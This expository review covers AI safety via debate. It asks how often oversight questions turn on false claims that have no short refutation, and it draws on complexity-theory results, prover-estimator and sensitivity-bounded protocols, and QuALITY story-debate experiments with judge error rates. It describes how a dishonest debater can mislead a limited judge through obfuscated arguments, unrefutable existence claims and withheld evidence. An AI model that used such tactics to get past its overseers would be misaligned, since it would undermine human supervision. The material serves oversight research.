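# How often AI oversight questions turn on claims that cannot be briefly refuted

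## What it means for a false claim to have no short refutation

AI safety via debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that a person cannot check unaided. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge with limited time and knowledge of the subject, either a human or a weaker model, picks the winner. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method as a way to train AI systems. A system earns reward for winning debates, so if honest arguments tend to win, training should push it towards honesty. Debate is part of scalable oversight, a field that looks for ways people can supervise systems more capable than themselves.

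In a debate, two debaters see a question and each state an answer. They then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit, and the judge decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, Bob says Bali, and Bali sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge hears only the line of argument that the debaters think decides the question, rather than a full comparison of Alaska and Bali.

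Debate rests on the premise that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", as Irving and colleagues put it, though they add that whether this holds in any particular setting is an empirical question. *Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of debate experiments at OpenAI in late 2019, gives a small example where it does hold. A dishonest debater claims that there are 9 primes up to 20, when there are 8. Pressed to break the count down, he says that 5 of them are no bigger than 10, and then that 2 of those 5 are bigger than 5. The judge now needs to check only 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10, of which only 7 is prime. Because the total was too high, the count for some part of the range also had to be too high, and the honest debater kept picking that part until it was small enough to check.

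Some false claims have no short refutation, so an honest debater can be right and still have nothing brief to point to. Debate could therefore supervise less work if real questions often depend on such claims, whether in code review, scientific advice, policy analysis or alignment research (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend).

### Witnesses and budgets

A *witness of falsity* is a piece of evidence that lets the judge see that a claim is false, such as an input on which a program fails, or a sentence from a source that contradicts what a debater said about it. The idea comes from computer science, where a problem can be very hard to solve even though its solutions are easy to check. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) uses a standard example, a logical formula with many true-or-false variables. To show that some setting of the variables makes the formula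 true, an AI system only has to provide that setting. The setting is also a witness of falsity for the claim that no such setting exists.

The judge's *budget* is the most text or evidence that the judge can check on one question. Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to reach the right answer more than 90% of the time with at most 10 minutes to read and decide, and they limited each debater's argument to 250 characters per round. In Irving and colleagues' toy experiment, a small image classifier judged which handwritten digit a hidden picture showed, with a budget of four or six pixels. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines a formal counterpart, which is the fewest bits that a judge must inspect to decide a debate correctly.

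An *unrefutable claim* is one that, if false, has no witness of falsity within the judge's budget. Many unrefutable claims are true, but the judge sees the same thing whether the claim is true or false: an opponent who has produced no refutation. A count of unrefutable claims therefore measures how many places an error could survive a debate, not how many errors there are.

### One function, two claims

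Suppose two debaters are arguing over a piece of code, and one of them says "this function sorts every list". If that is false, the function gets some list wrong, and the other debater can refute the claim by showing one such list. For example, if the function drops repeated values, it returns 1, 3 when given 3, 1, 3. The refutation takes only those five numbers, and the judge can see from them that a 3 is missing.

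Suppose a claimant says that some input crashes a function. If the claim is false, no single input can refute it. The opponent can show the judge a thousand inputs that run without crashing, and the claimant can answer that a different input causes the crash. To refute the claim, the opponent has to test every input or prove that none of them crashes the function. Testing every input is usually impractical. A function of a single 64-bit integer has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and testing a billion per second would take nearly 600 years. A proof can be short when the function is short, but for a large program with many dependencies it may be far too long for a judge to read.

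The same question can be easy or hard to settle depending on which debater is lying. Suppose two debaters disagree about whether a function ever crashes. If it does, the honest debater can refute the liar by giving an input that causes the crash. If it never crashes, the liar can claim that it crashes on some unspecified input, and the honest debater has no single example that refutes this.

A *burden of proof rule* spares the honest debater from having to refute such a claim. It requires a debater who asserts something to give the basis for it or lose the point. For example, a debater who claims that a program crashes on some input must name that input, and the judge then runs the program on it. If he names none, he loses the point.

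### Why a witness can be missing

Sometimes the evidence against a claim is spread over many sources. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) imagine a social science claim that would hold if most of the published papers on the subject were correct and supported it. If there are 99 papers and the claim is false, at least 50 of them fail to support it, but no single paper shows that the claim is false. To see this directly, the judge would have to go through all 50.

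Making the claimant list her supporting papers helps, though how much depends on how many she lists beyond the 50 she needs. If she lists 66 and the claim is false, at least 17 must be bad, so an opponent who checks one at random finds a bad one about a quarter of the time. If she lists exactly 50, one bad paper is enough to defeat the claim, but her opponent may have to read all 50 to find it. Li and colleagues would have her lose in that case because her claim is so sensitive to a single error.

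A false claim about a long computation can still have a short refutation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a debate in which one debater writes out every step of the computation, the other points to a step that does not follow, and the judge checks only that step. For a circuit of about a million logic gates, the judge has to read at most 23 bits. The proof assumes all-powerful debaters who can always find the bad step, and real debaters can't always find it. But a wrong computation has at least one wrong step, while a false claim about what 99 papers show on balance may have no single error to point to.

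In other cases, the evidence exists but the judge cannot obtain it. In the plainest example from Irving and colleagues, two debaters cannot usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin. Their digit experiment is a subtler example, because the debaters could reveal only nonzero pixels, which are parts of the pen stroke. The successful lies were mostly claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9, such as calling a 5 an 8 or a 4 a 9. An honest debater could have shown that a 5 was not an 8 by revealing an empty pixel where the stroke of an 8 should run, but the rules forbade it. Irving and colleagues think this restriction probably explains the pattern. If so, these lies had a one-pixel refutation that both debaters could see but could not show the judge.

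Lawsuits face the same obstacle. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) studies people who challenge AI systems in court and finds that many of their claims fail before trial. Challengers need clear enough evidence to justify a request for discovery (court-ordered access to the other side's records), but without discovery they cannot get that evidence, which private companies increasingly control.

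Sometimes no evidence exists to refute a false claim. One example, from the online discussion of the essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, is the question of what Plato had for lunch two days before he met Socrates. If he had fish but no record shows it, a debater who says bread is no easier to refute than one who says fish. One participant replied that the honest answer is that nobody can tell from the information available. Irving and colleagues also want judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance, but only if the debater can argue successfully that the ignorance is justified, since otherwise "I don't know" would win every debate.

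These cases need different remedies. More reading time helps with the 50 papers, and a court order or an open dataset helps when somebody else holds the evidence, but none of these helps with the claim about Plato's lunch.

A false claim with no short refutation differs from one that has a short refutation neither debater can find. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* uses the example of RSA-2048, a number too large for either debater to factor. A factor would refute, in one line of arithmetic, the claim that the number is prime, but neither debater can produce one. Obfuscated arguments exploit this weakness.

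### Who has to produce the evidence

Debate set-ups often put the burden on the person refuting a claim. Under the rules that Barnes and colleagues used, an argument counted as correct if the opponent could not show a flaw in it. Irving and colleagues describe a game about whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, in which each debater may reveal a single pixel. If Alice states the colour of a pixel and Bob does not use his own pixel to contradict her, he has in effect admitted that she is right. This rule works well when every false claim has a short refutation, but a false claim without one is counted as correct.

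The discussion of *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* contains the opposite default. If one player merely states an answer, the other can score points by replying that the first "offers no argument for its position". Courts have long worked this way. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) explains that a court still decides a case when the evidence is insufficient, using rules about which party an unproven fact counts against. These rules usually start by requiring each party to prove its own claims. Some legal systems separate the burden of production, the duty to present any evidence at all, from the burden of persuasion, the duty to convince the court with it. A burden of proof rule in debate is closer to the burden of production.

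Such a rule only decides who loses when evidence is missing, and sometimes the loser is right. A reviewer who correctly suspects a crash but cannot reproduce it loses, as do the debater who says "fish" and a plaintiff with a good case whose evidence is on the defendant's servers. The rule reduces the number of false claims that are accepted but causes more true ones to be rejected, which may make it a poor choice for code review if a missed crash does far more harm than a false alarm.

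Whether a false claim has a short refutation also depends heavily on what the judge accepts as one. A debater who correctly says that RSA-2048 is not prime will lose if the judge requires an example, in this case a factor, because she doesn't have one. But if the judge accepts a proof instead, she can run a primality test and prove that the test is reliable.

### What a count has to state

A question counts as affected if its *decisive claim*, the claim whose truth settles which answer is right, cannot be refuted within a stated budget. Other unrefutable claims made during the debate do not count. Anyone reporting the share of affected questions also has to state the population of questions, the budget, and whether a burden of proof rule applies, because the share depends on all three.

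The effect of the budget is the easiest to predict. Raising it can only lower the share of questions without a short refutation, because a witness that fits a small budget also fits a larger one. The digit experiment roughly illustrates this. When the liar had to commit to a false digit in advance and a search program chose the moves for both sides, the liar won on 14.8% of images with four pixels and 11.1% with six. These win rates don't measure the share itself, because the judge may have misread pixels that were good enough. Reading handwritten digits is also a task that few people need help overseeing.

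The population of questions probably matters more, and researchers choose their questions to suit the experiment. Barnes and colleagues looked for physics problems with one clearly right answer but no simple, decisive argument for it. They had trouble with a question about slinkies, because videos settled what happens but nobody on the team could find a compelling explanation of why. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) objects that most findings on debate come from set-ups that deny the judge the reference material. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) likewise notes that experiments often study judges who lack decisive evidence, and it turns to domains with verifiable answers instead. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) put factual claims about COVID-19 to human judges. None of these sets of questions is a sample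 of what a code reviewer or policy analyst handles in an ordinary week, so the share of hard-to-refute claims in one of them may not hold for that work. The same issue arises in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* assumes good human judgement only over "the relevant distribution of human-judged queries", and leaves the developer to specify that distribution.

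If a debater falsely claims that something exists and has no basis for it, as with "some input crashes this function", the claim can count as having no short refutation unless a burden of proof rule applies. Under the rule, a debater with no basis loses, so the count includes only claims whose basis is too long for the judge to check or is hidden from the judge. In a field where people mostly argue about whether something exists (a bug, a side effect, an earlier paper with the same result), applying the rule could greatly reduce the share of questions that depend on claims with no short refutation. It should matter less where they argue about the balance of many studies.

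Nobody seems to have directly measured the share of questions that turn on claims without short refutations, for any population of questions. Two literature searches, the second a check on the first, found no such measurement, though neither was exhaustive. Debate researchers Barnes and Christiano believe that "many important decisions can't be justified with arguments small or robust enough to ..." through debate, but they don't say how many, or out of which decisions.

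## What complexity theory says about which claims lack short refutations

Computational complexity theory sorts problems into classes by how fast the time or memory needed to solve them grows as the problems get larger. Irving and colleagues use these classes to work out which questions a limited judge could settle by watching a debate. In their model, the judge is a computer program that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or the cube. The debaters have unlimited computing power.

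### From one statement to many

A judge with no help can answer the questions in the class P, which are the yes-or-no questions that a computer can solve in polynomial time. If a debater may make one statement, the judge can also answer questions in NP, where every "yes" has a proof short enough to check in polynomial time. "Does this fast program crash on some short input?" belongs to NP, because an input that crashes the program proves that the answer is "yes".

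A problem in NP is guaranteed to have a short proof only when the answer is yes. A claim that something holds in every case can be briefly refuted with a counterexample if it is false, but it may have no short proof if it is true. Such claims make up the class co-NP, which most computer scientists believe differs from NP, although nobody has proved it. Of the two claims about code in the last section, "this function sorts every list" is a co-NP claim and "some input crashes this function" is an NP claim.

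Many claims have neither a short proof nor a short refutation. "White can force a win from this position" means that White has a move such that, whatever Black replies, White has another good move, and so on to the end of the game, so no single move can settle the claim. Each extra statement in a debate lets the judge handle one more layer of "there is a move such that, for every reply". Irving and colleagues show that if the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. In their example from the board game Go, a novice can't tell whether a move by AlphaZero, a superhuman Go program, is any good, but if two copies of the program play the game out, the novice can count the score.

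In the prime-counting debate in the last section, an exchange makes up for a missing witness, and the same method works on far larger ranges. Suppose Alice misstates how many of the 18 billion billion 64-bit numbers are prime. No single prime exposes the error. But if Alice has to count the primes in each half of the range, and Bob keeps picking a half she has got wrong, a single number remains after 64 halvings. The judge only has to check that each pair of counts adds up to Alice's count for the range being split, then test the last number for primality. The result of that test refutes Alice only when combined with her earlier answers. A witness of falsity can therefore include a trail of the liar's answers, and the judge's budget has to cover the whole trail.

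### What the debaters have to know

Bob can win this exchange only if he knows which half has the wrong count. The best known method of counting primes exactly takes a number of steps roughly equal to the square root of the size of the range. For 64-bit numbers that is about four billion steps, which a computer can manage. For 400-bit numbers it is about 10 to the power of 60, which no computer could finish, although the judge would need only 400 rounds. The PSPACE result avoids this problem because it assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power.

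Irving and colleagues call their results analogies and do not expect practical machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* is more sceptical. It argues that even a superhuman AI system is unlikely to solve the worst cases of the hardest NP problems, and that such a system's advantage over people probably comes from facts it has learned. On this view, AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, succeeds because it has learned something about the cases that occur in nature.

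Halving fails when the honest debater can't tell which half is wrong. Nobody can factor RSA-2048, the number from the last section, but a quick test shows that it isn't prime. A liar can claim that it has no factor in the lower half of the possible range and none in the upper half. Both debaters know that one of these claims is false, but neither knows which. If the honest debater guesses, the chance of having picked the false half every time after ten halvings is about one in a thousand. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular trick would work in a real debate, because an honest debater might convince the judge that factoring is much harder than testing for primality. They worry about arguments with the same structure in which the honest debater has no such explanation to offer.

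They concluded that if the honest debater has limited computing power, a judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debater could verify with that power. For debaters limited to P, those are the conclusions in the class MA, named after Merlin, who supplies a written proof, and Arthur, who checks it. MA resembles NP, except that Arthur may make random choices and may sometimes be wrong. If the answer is yes, some proof convinces him more than two thirds of the time, and if it is no, every proof convinces him less than one third of the time.

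The limit comes from how much a debater can write. A debater that runs in polynomial time can write an argument of polynomial length in terms the judge understands, and the opponent can then quote a contradiction or an unsupported statement from it. A commenter on Barnes and Christiano's post agrees that this works, but points out that it gives MA and not the PSPACE they had hoped for. With a longer argument, the debaters would be arguing over parts that neither of them has examined.

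Barnes and Christiano think this caused serious trouble in the debates they ran between people. An expert can often be justifiably 90% confident in an answer but unable to write, in a reasonable time, an argument for it that a layperson could check at every step. The expert may rely on concepts the layperson lacks, or on a feel for the subject gained from seeing many cases. A false answer to such a question can survive because the honest debater cannot spell out what they know.

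### Writing out the whole argument

The first of three later protocols stays within the MA limit and aims to reduce the work that debate requires. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) analyses the kind of debate described in the last section, in which one debater writes out every step and the other challenges one. If the task takes a million steps, the honest debater does roughly twenty times that much work, up to a constant factor, and the number of human judgements does not grow with the size of the task. The honest debater can win even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

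People disagree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also treat human judgement as probabilistic. In their example, an AI system reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn. It excludes one study and estimates a 3/4 chance that a person would find a clear flaw in it. If the opponent objects, human raters look at the study, and the first system wins the point if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 3/4.

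Small errors in such estimates can add up over a long task. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require that, if no single estimate is off by more than some small amount, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most K times that amount. An average over many people's answers meets this condition with a small K. Computing whether an odd number of people said yes requires a large K, because one changed answer reverses the result. The number of human judgements needed grows with the square of K. Even when K is 1, the constants in the published protocol, taken literally, call for millions of samples at the disputed step.

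The main drawback is that somebody has to write out the full argument in steps a person could check. For software, this would mean writing documentation that answers every plausible criticism in advance. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a very powerful system may do things for which there is no human-checkable record of manageable length.

### Putting a probability on each step

The second protocol is meant to avoid writing everything out. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) gives the two debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, states the probability that each one is true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim until it reaches something a human can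 judge.

Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. The one Alice picks is probably true, and if it is, Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the flaw the same way in the next round, he is off by at most one point. Alice's reward depends on the size of Bob's error, so she gains almost nothing from an argument whose flaw she can't locate herself.

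An honest Bob wins on average, with computing power comparable to Alice's, whatever kind of argument she uses. However, the proof's bound on his work includes a factor of 2 to the power of three times the number of subclaims per step, which is about a billion for ten subclaims. For an argument that rests on 99 papers at once, the bound would far exceed any feasible amount of computation.

An honest Alice wins only if she can answer her own subclaims and her argument is *stable*. Suppose each subclaim has at most a small chance *p* of being wrong. The argument is stable to degree ρ if the conclusion then has at most a ρ × *p* chance of being wrong. The 2025 version of the paper defined stability differently, which caused an error in its main theorem. Three of the authors found the error and corrected it in the July 2026 version.

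### The 99 papers again

The same three, with Brown-Cohen, wrote the paper on sensitive debates that introduced the 99 papers. Li and colleagues show that the stability condition is equivalent to a limit on *fractional block sensitivity*, an existing measure of how easily a few errors can overturn a result. In their protocol, Alice again breaks her claim into subclaims and says whether each is true. Bob then computes the sensitivity of her argument. If it exceeds a limit fixed in advance, she loses at once. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate moves to that subclaim.

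Bob gives each subclaim a weight, so that any set of subclaims whose errors would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest possible sum of all the weights. When Alice lists 66 of the 99 papers, 17 must be bad to defeat her, so each of the 66 gets a weight of 1/17, and the sum is 66/17, or about 4. When she lists 50, one bad paper defeats her, so each needs a weight of 1, and the sum is 50.

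If Alice's claim is false, Bob's chance of picking a bad paper is at least 1 divided by the sensitivity. For each paper he samples, that is about 1/4 in the first case and can be as low as 1/50 in the second. To be 95% sure of finding a bad paper, he would have to read about 10 of the 66 papers in the first case and 48 of the 50 in the second. The sensitivity falls quickly as Alice's margin grows, to about 9 if she lists 55 papers and 5.5 if she lists 60.

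The difference grows when the debate has several levels. Whether a paper is sound may depend on a set of analyses, and each analysis on a set of measurements. To expose a lie at the top, Bob has to sample a false subclaim at every level. With three levels and a sensitivity of 4, his chance of doing so in one run of the debate is at least 1 in 64 (4³). With a sensitivity of 50, it can be as low as 1 in 125,000 (50³). At those odds, he would need about 190 runs for 95% confidence at a sensitivity of 4, and about 374,000 at a sensitivity of 50. Checking every item in a three-level tree with 99 branches at each step would take about 970,000 checks, so random sampling saves little at a sensitivity of 50.

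This protocol gives a stronger guarantee than prover-estimator debate because it works on each individual question, not just on average over many. Bob can also follow one fixed procedure whatever Alice does, whereas in prover-estimator debate his winning strategy depends on hers.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol of the same general kind could do much better. If an argument has three levels and every step has a sensitivity of at least 50, a checker who asks 1,000 questions can be at most 0.8 percentage points more likely to accept the argument when it is true than when it is false. This holds even if Bob is honest, works with the judge and can see the whole argument. The proof uses the fact that, however the checker chooses questions, there is some set of answers that would overturn the conclusion if they were wrong but that the checker is very unlikely to ask about. Changing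 only those answers almost never changes what the checker sees.

This limit applies to the total number of questions that Bob and the judge ask, including Bob's predictions of what a human would say. The judge can still ask very few of them. If Bob searches all 50 papers and finds the bad one, the judge may need to look only at that paper. Many highly sensitive false claims therefore have a short refutation, but finding it may take more work than an honest debater can do.

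The proof also treats human judgement as a *black box*. The debaters and the judge can ask what a person would say about a question, but they cannot inspect how the person arrives at the answer. Some of the most powerful results in complexity theory require inspecting the computation. In one, a single untrusted prover with unlimited computing power can convince a polynomial-time checker of the correct answer to any problem in PSPACE, but the method needs the computation's code. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could read the "code" of human judgement. They leave open whether some weaker relaxation would help, or whether Bob could exploit the limits on Alice's computing power.

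### What happens to true claims

A rule against sensitive arguments also rejects some true claims. If exactly 50 of the 99 papers are sound and support the claim, Alice is right but still loses. Like a burden of proof, the limit on sensitivity protects the judge from false claims, but it makes honest debaters lose when their evidence is barely sufficient.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Li and colleagues consider the restriction natural, since an argument deserves suspicion anyway if it depends on fuzzy human judgement at every step and fails when one judgement is wrong. In the prover-estimator paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that stability affects only how useful debate is, because an honest Bob can defeat false claims without stability. They also point out that Alice needs only one stable argument for a conclusion, however many unstable ones exist.

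Barnes and Christiano wanted a way to tell long honest arguments from long dishonest ones, and a protocol that rejects both doesn't provide it. In their physics debates, honest arguments also tended to become long chains in which an error at any of many points could undermine the whole. If a conclusion needs all 100 steps of such a chain to be correct, its sensitivity is 100, so a sound mathematical proof laid out that way would fail on this measure. A proof that a computer can check doesn't need a debate, but an informal proof may.

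A debater can sometimes avoid this problem by making a weaker claim. If 50 of the 99 papers support a conclusion, the claim that between 40 and 60 do has a sensitivity of 9, because at least 11 papers would have to change sides to make it false. That claim may be enough for a reader who wants to know the state of the evidence, but it doesn't help an official who has to approve or reject a drug under a rule that follows the majority.

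How much the stability requirement limits debate therefore depends on how often a true answer has no stable argument that the debater can find. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that such cases can exist, even when the debater could answer every subclaim correctly.

### How rare sensitive questions would have to be

We can't use complexity classes to estimate how common claims without short refutations are. The classes describe how the time or memory needed to solve a problem grows as its inputs grow without limit. A particular code change or drug review has a fixed size, so we can't predict how long a debate over it would take from the fact that it is "a PSPACE question".

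The theorems on stability come closer, because they connect the share of unstable questions to the accuracy of a trained system. If a developer using prover-estimator debate wants a guarantee that the prover answers more than 95% of questions correctly, with a stability of 4 and three levels, the theorem requires that no more than about 1 question in 25,600 lack a stable argument, and that no more than the same share contain subclaims the prover cannot answer. This condition is sufficient but may not be necessary, so training could work well with many more unstable questions. But the guarantee does not apply if, say, 1% of questions are unstable.

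The protocol of Li and colleagues tolerates unstable questions better, because its guarantee holds for each question separately and an unstable question does not weaken the result for the others. The debate still can't confirm a true answer that is supported only by sensitive arguments. These guarantees also assume that human answers are reliable in the end. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* shows that in some training problems each wrong verdict by the judge can lead to several wrong answers by the system.

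To use the theory to estimate what share of oversight questions depend on claims without short refutations, somebody would have to sample real questions, look for the most stable argument for each true answer, and record its sensitivity and number of levels. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect the sensitivity to be small in empirical science and legal argument, where conclusions rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence. Their worked example is a drug that two thirds of studies find effective, and the sensitivity would be very different if the studies were split almost evenly.

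## Debates over stories the judge has not read

The closest substitute for a sample of real oversight questions is a series of experiments in which people or language models debate questions about short stories. The debaters have read the story, but the judge sees only the extracts they quote, so the story is a *hidden source*. Because every question has a known right answer, researchers can count how often the judge gets it wrong and look for the reasons.

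### The QuALITY questions

The questions come from *QuALITY* (2021), a multiple-choice reading test by Pang, Parrish and colleagues. They hired 22 freelance writers, most with a degree or professional experience in literature or teaching. The writers read texts of roughly 1,500 to 6,000 words, mainly old science fiction stories, and wrote ten questions about each, with four possible answers per question. Pang and colleagues asked for questions that had one clear answer and drew on several parts of the text.

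Five people answered each question under time pressure to test how hard it was. They saw the question and its four possible answers first, then had 40 seconds to skim the text or search it for keywords, and 5 more seconds to choose an answer after the text disappeared. Another three or five people read the whole text without a time limit. If most of the timed readers chose a wrong answer, the question went into the HARD half of the test. Question writers earned a bonus for these questions, which gave them a reason to avoid questions that a keyword search could answer.

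Pang and colleagues dropped a question if most of the unhurried readers called it ambiguous or unanswerable, or if no answer won a majority. That left 6,737 of the 7,620 questions, 3,360 of them HARD. When three new readers answered a sample of the questions, their majority answer was right on 89.1% of the HARD questions and 97.0% of the EASY ones.

Finally, the unhurried readers rated how much of the text a person needs in order to answer correctly:

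| Text needed | HARD | EASY |
|---|---|---|
| Only a sentence or two | 18.7% | 26.1% |
| A long paragraph or two | 55.2% | 52.2% |
| At least a third of the passage | 26.1% | 21.7% |

So 81.3% of the ratings in the HARD half call for at least a long paragraph or two, against 73.9% in the EASY half.

The readers hardly agreed about which questions belonged in the bottom row, so it is an unreliable estimate of the share of questions that no short extract can settle. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, had a median of 0.12 for these ratings and 0.71 for the readers' answers to the questions. Two readers who chose the same answer could easily disagree about whether reaching it took a sentence or a third of the story. The ratings also differ little between the two halves, so the amount of text needed explains little of what makes a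 question hard to answer in 45 seconds. A question may be hard simply because the decisive sentence shares no keywords with it.

The ratings also measure how much text a person needs to *answer* a question. The debates show that a debater can often refute a wrong answer with much less.

### From no effect to 84%

The earliest debates on these questions did not help judges. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) reduced each question to one right and one wrong answer. For each answer, a writer produced an argument of up to 500 characters and picked up to three extracts of up to 250 characters. Crowdworkers then had 90 seconds to decide, with the whole story on screen. On questions where hurried readers had chosen the wrong answer and unhurried readers had considered it the best decoy, the crowdworkers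 were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the extracts added, and 71.7% with both extracts and arguments.

*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments. The 16 best judges from a pilot had up to five minutes per judgement. They were right 74.8% of the time with the story and extracts, and 72.2% when they also read the arguments and counter-arguments. The difference was not statistically significant.

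In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) suspect that judges in those experiments learned more from skimming the story than from the debaters. The debaters also never had to defend a claim for long. Michael and colleagues therefore hid the story from judges completely and let debates run until the judge wanted to stop. Their 19 participants took turns as debaters and judges, and 12 of them were members of New York University's debate team.

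In each turn a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotation. The software highlighted quotations so that the judge knew they were genuine. After each round the judge could ask questions and had to state a probability for each answer. The judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. With no extra rounds, a judge who gave the right answer 50% scored −1, and one who gave it 99% scored about −0.01. Under this rule, judges could expect to score best by reporting what they believed.

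Michael and colleagues compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single expert argues for one answer and the judge questions them. The expert argues for the right answer half the time, and the judge doesn't know when. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. When the expert in a consultancy argued for the wrong answer, judges accepted it 40% of the time. With GPT-4 in place of the human experts, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. Michael and colleagues think GPT-4 was too bad at deceiving judges for an opponent to make much difference.

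Language models did better in the next experiment, reported in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Khan, Hughes and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and used the most persuasive one. Each transcript had three rounds and at most 900 words.

| Judge | Question alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |
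| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

When Khan and colleagues made the debaters more persuasive, model judges became more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies.

Kenton and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison to mathematics, coding, logic and multimodal reasoning. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller on these tasks, and debate had a weak effect or none when the judge could see all the relevant information. Part of debate's success with hidden stories may therefore come from showing the judge evidence they could not otherwise see, rather than from better checking.

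### Finding a passage and pointing to it

The debates that Michael and colleagues ran between people lasted 2.7 rounds on average, and the two debaters together revealed 3.5% of the story, or about 970 characters (170 words). The researchers had excluded questions that the unhurried readers thought a sentence or two would answer. If many of the remaining questions needed a third of the story, which is about 9,200 characters on average, judges who saw about a tenth of that text should have scored much lower than the 84% they achieved.

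One explanation is that a reader needs most of the text to find the relevant part, while a debater who has already found it only has to quote it. The readers in *QuALITY* also had to rule out three wrong answers, but a debater has to refute only one. Because only one of the debate's two answers can be right, an extract that establishes the true answer also refutes the false one.

One of the published transcripts shows how large the difference can be. In "The Cool War", a Russian spy called Pashkov sells small arms to two Cubans, and the judge has to decide whether Pashkov wants to use them as scapegoats or wants them to cause trouble for the Americans. The honest debater quoted two sentences, totaling 40 words. In one, Pashkov leaves an invoice in a stolen car after taking it from the Cubans. In the other, someone reports finding the car and the invoice. The judge finished 99% sure of the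 right answer, that Pashkov wanted scapegoats.

A different judge got the same question in a consultancy, where the consultant argued for the wrong answer. The consultant quoted pages of dialogue, including Pashkov's remark that he favours any disturbance close to the United States. When the judge asked for the best evidence on the other side, the consultant mentioned that the Cubans had ended up under arrest but left out the planted invoice. After eleven turns, the judge chose the wrong answer with 60% confidence, without having seen the 40-word refutation of it. Michael and colleagues picked this example because it was striking, so it does not show how common such cases are.

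The difference between how much text it takes to confirm a claim and how much it takes to refute it is largest for claims that something is absent. One question in the two-turn experiment asks whether an alien ship is delivering its passengers to its masters or to bounty hunters. The honest writer says that the story never mentions bounty hunters. A judge would have to read the whole story to confirm this, but one sentence from the story would refute it if it were false. A burden of proof rule would settle the matter by requiring the other side to quote a mention. Here the honest side could also refute the bounty hunter answer directly, because the ship says that its masters only want to question and examine the passengers.

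The judge doesn't see all the relevant text, though. Debaters spend much of their space summarising the plot, and the judge accepts a summary largely because the opponent doesn't dispute it. Michael and colleagues found that consultants quoted more per round than debaters did, and suggest that they had to because nobody was challenging their claims. If an opponent overlooks a false summary, the quotations may not expose it. The 170 words are therefore the amount of direct evidence a judge needed when two informed debaters could challenge each other's claims.

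### From judge errors to a share

These results allow a rough estimate of the share of questions that lack a short refutation. Suppose judges can only guess on those questions, so they get half of them wrong, and never make a mistake on the others. The share is then twice the error rate. Judges in Michael and colleagues' debates were wrong 16% of the time, which gives a share of 32%.

Some of those errors may not be the judges' fault. After each debate, the debaters rated whether the official answer was correct. They thought about 3% were probably or definitely wrong and another 10% could go either way. From this, Michael and colleagues estimated that even a perfect judge would score about 92.5%. The judges scored 8.5 percentage points below that ceiling, and by this measure the share falls to 17%.

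Both figures depend on a number of assumptions:

- Judges guess on questions that have no short refutation. If the debate gives them useful hints, they do better than guessing and the true share is higher. If a skilled liar misleads them, it is lower.
- Judges make no mistakes on the other questions. Any mistakes there lower the share.
- The honest debater finds the refutation and uses it. Whenever this fails, the estimate wrongly counts a refutable claim.
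- The dishonest debater argues as well as possible. Michael and colleagues worry that better lies exist that their debaters never found, which would raise the share.
- The judge's budget is whatever the judge chose to read. A judge who stopped after one round might have seen a refutation in the next.
- The debates are a fair sample of independent questions. In fact, some questions came up more than once, and judges varied in skill.
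- For the 17% figure, faulty questions cost judges exactly as many points as the ceiling implies.

The first two matter most, and simple algebra shows how much. If *s* is the share without a short refutation, *u* is the judge's error rate on those questions and *r* is the error rate on the rest, the overall error rate is *s* × *u* + (1 − *s*) × *r*. Setting this to 16% gives the following shares:

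| Error rate on refutable questions (*r*) | Share if judges get half the others wrong | Share if judges get a quarter of the others wrong |
|---|---|---|
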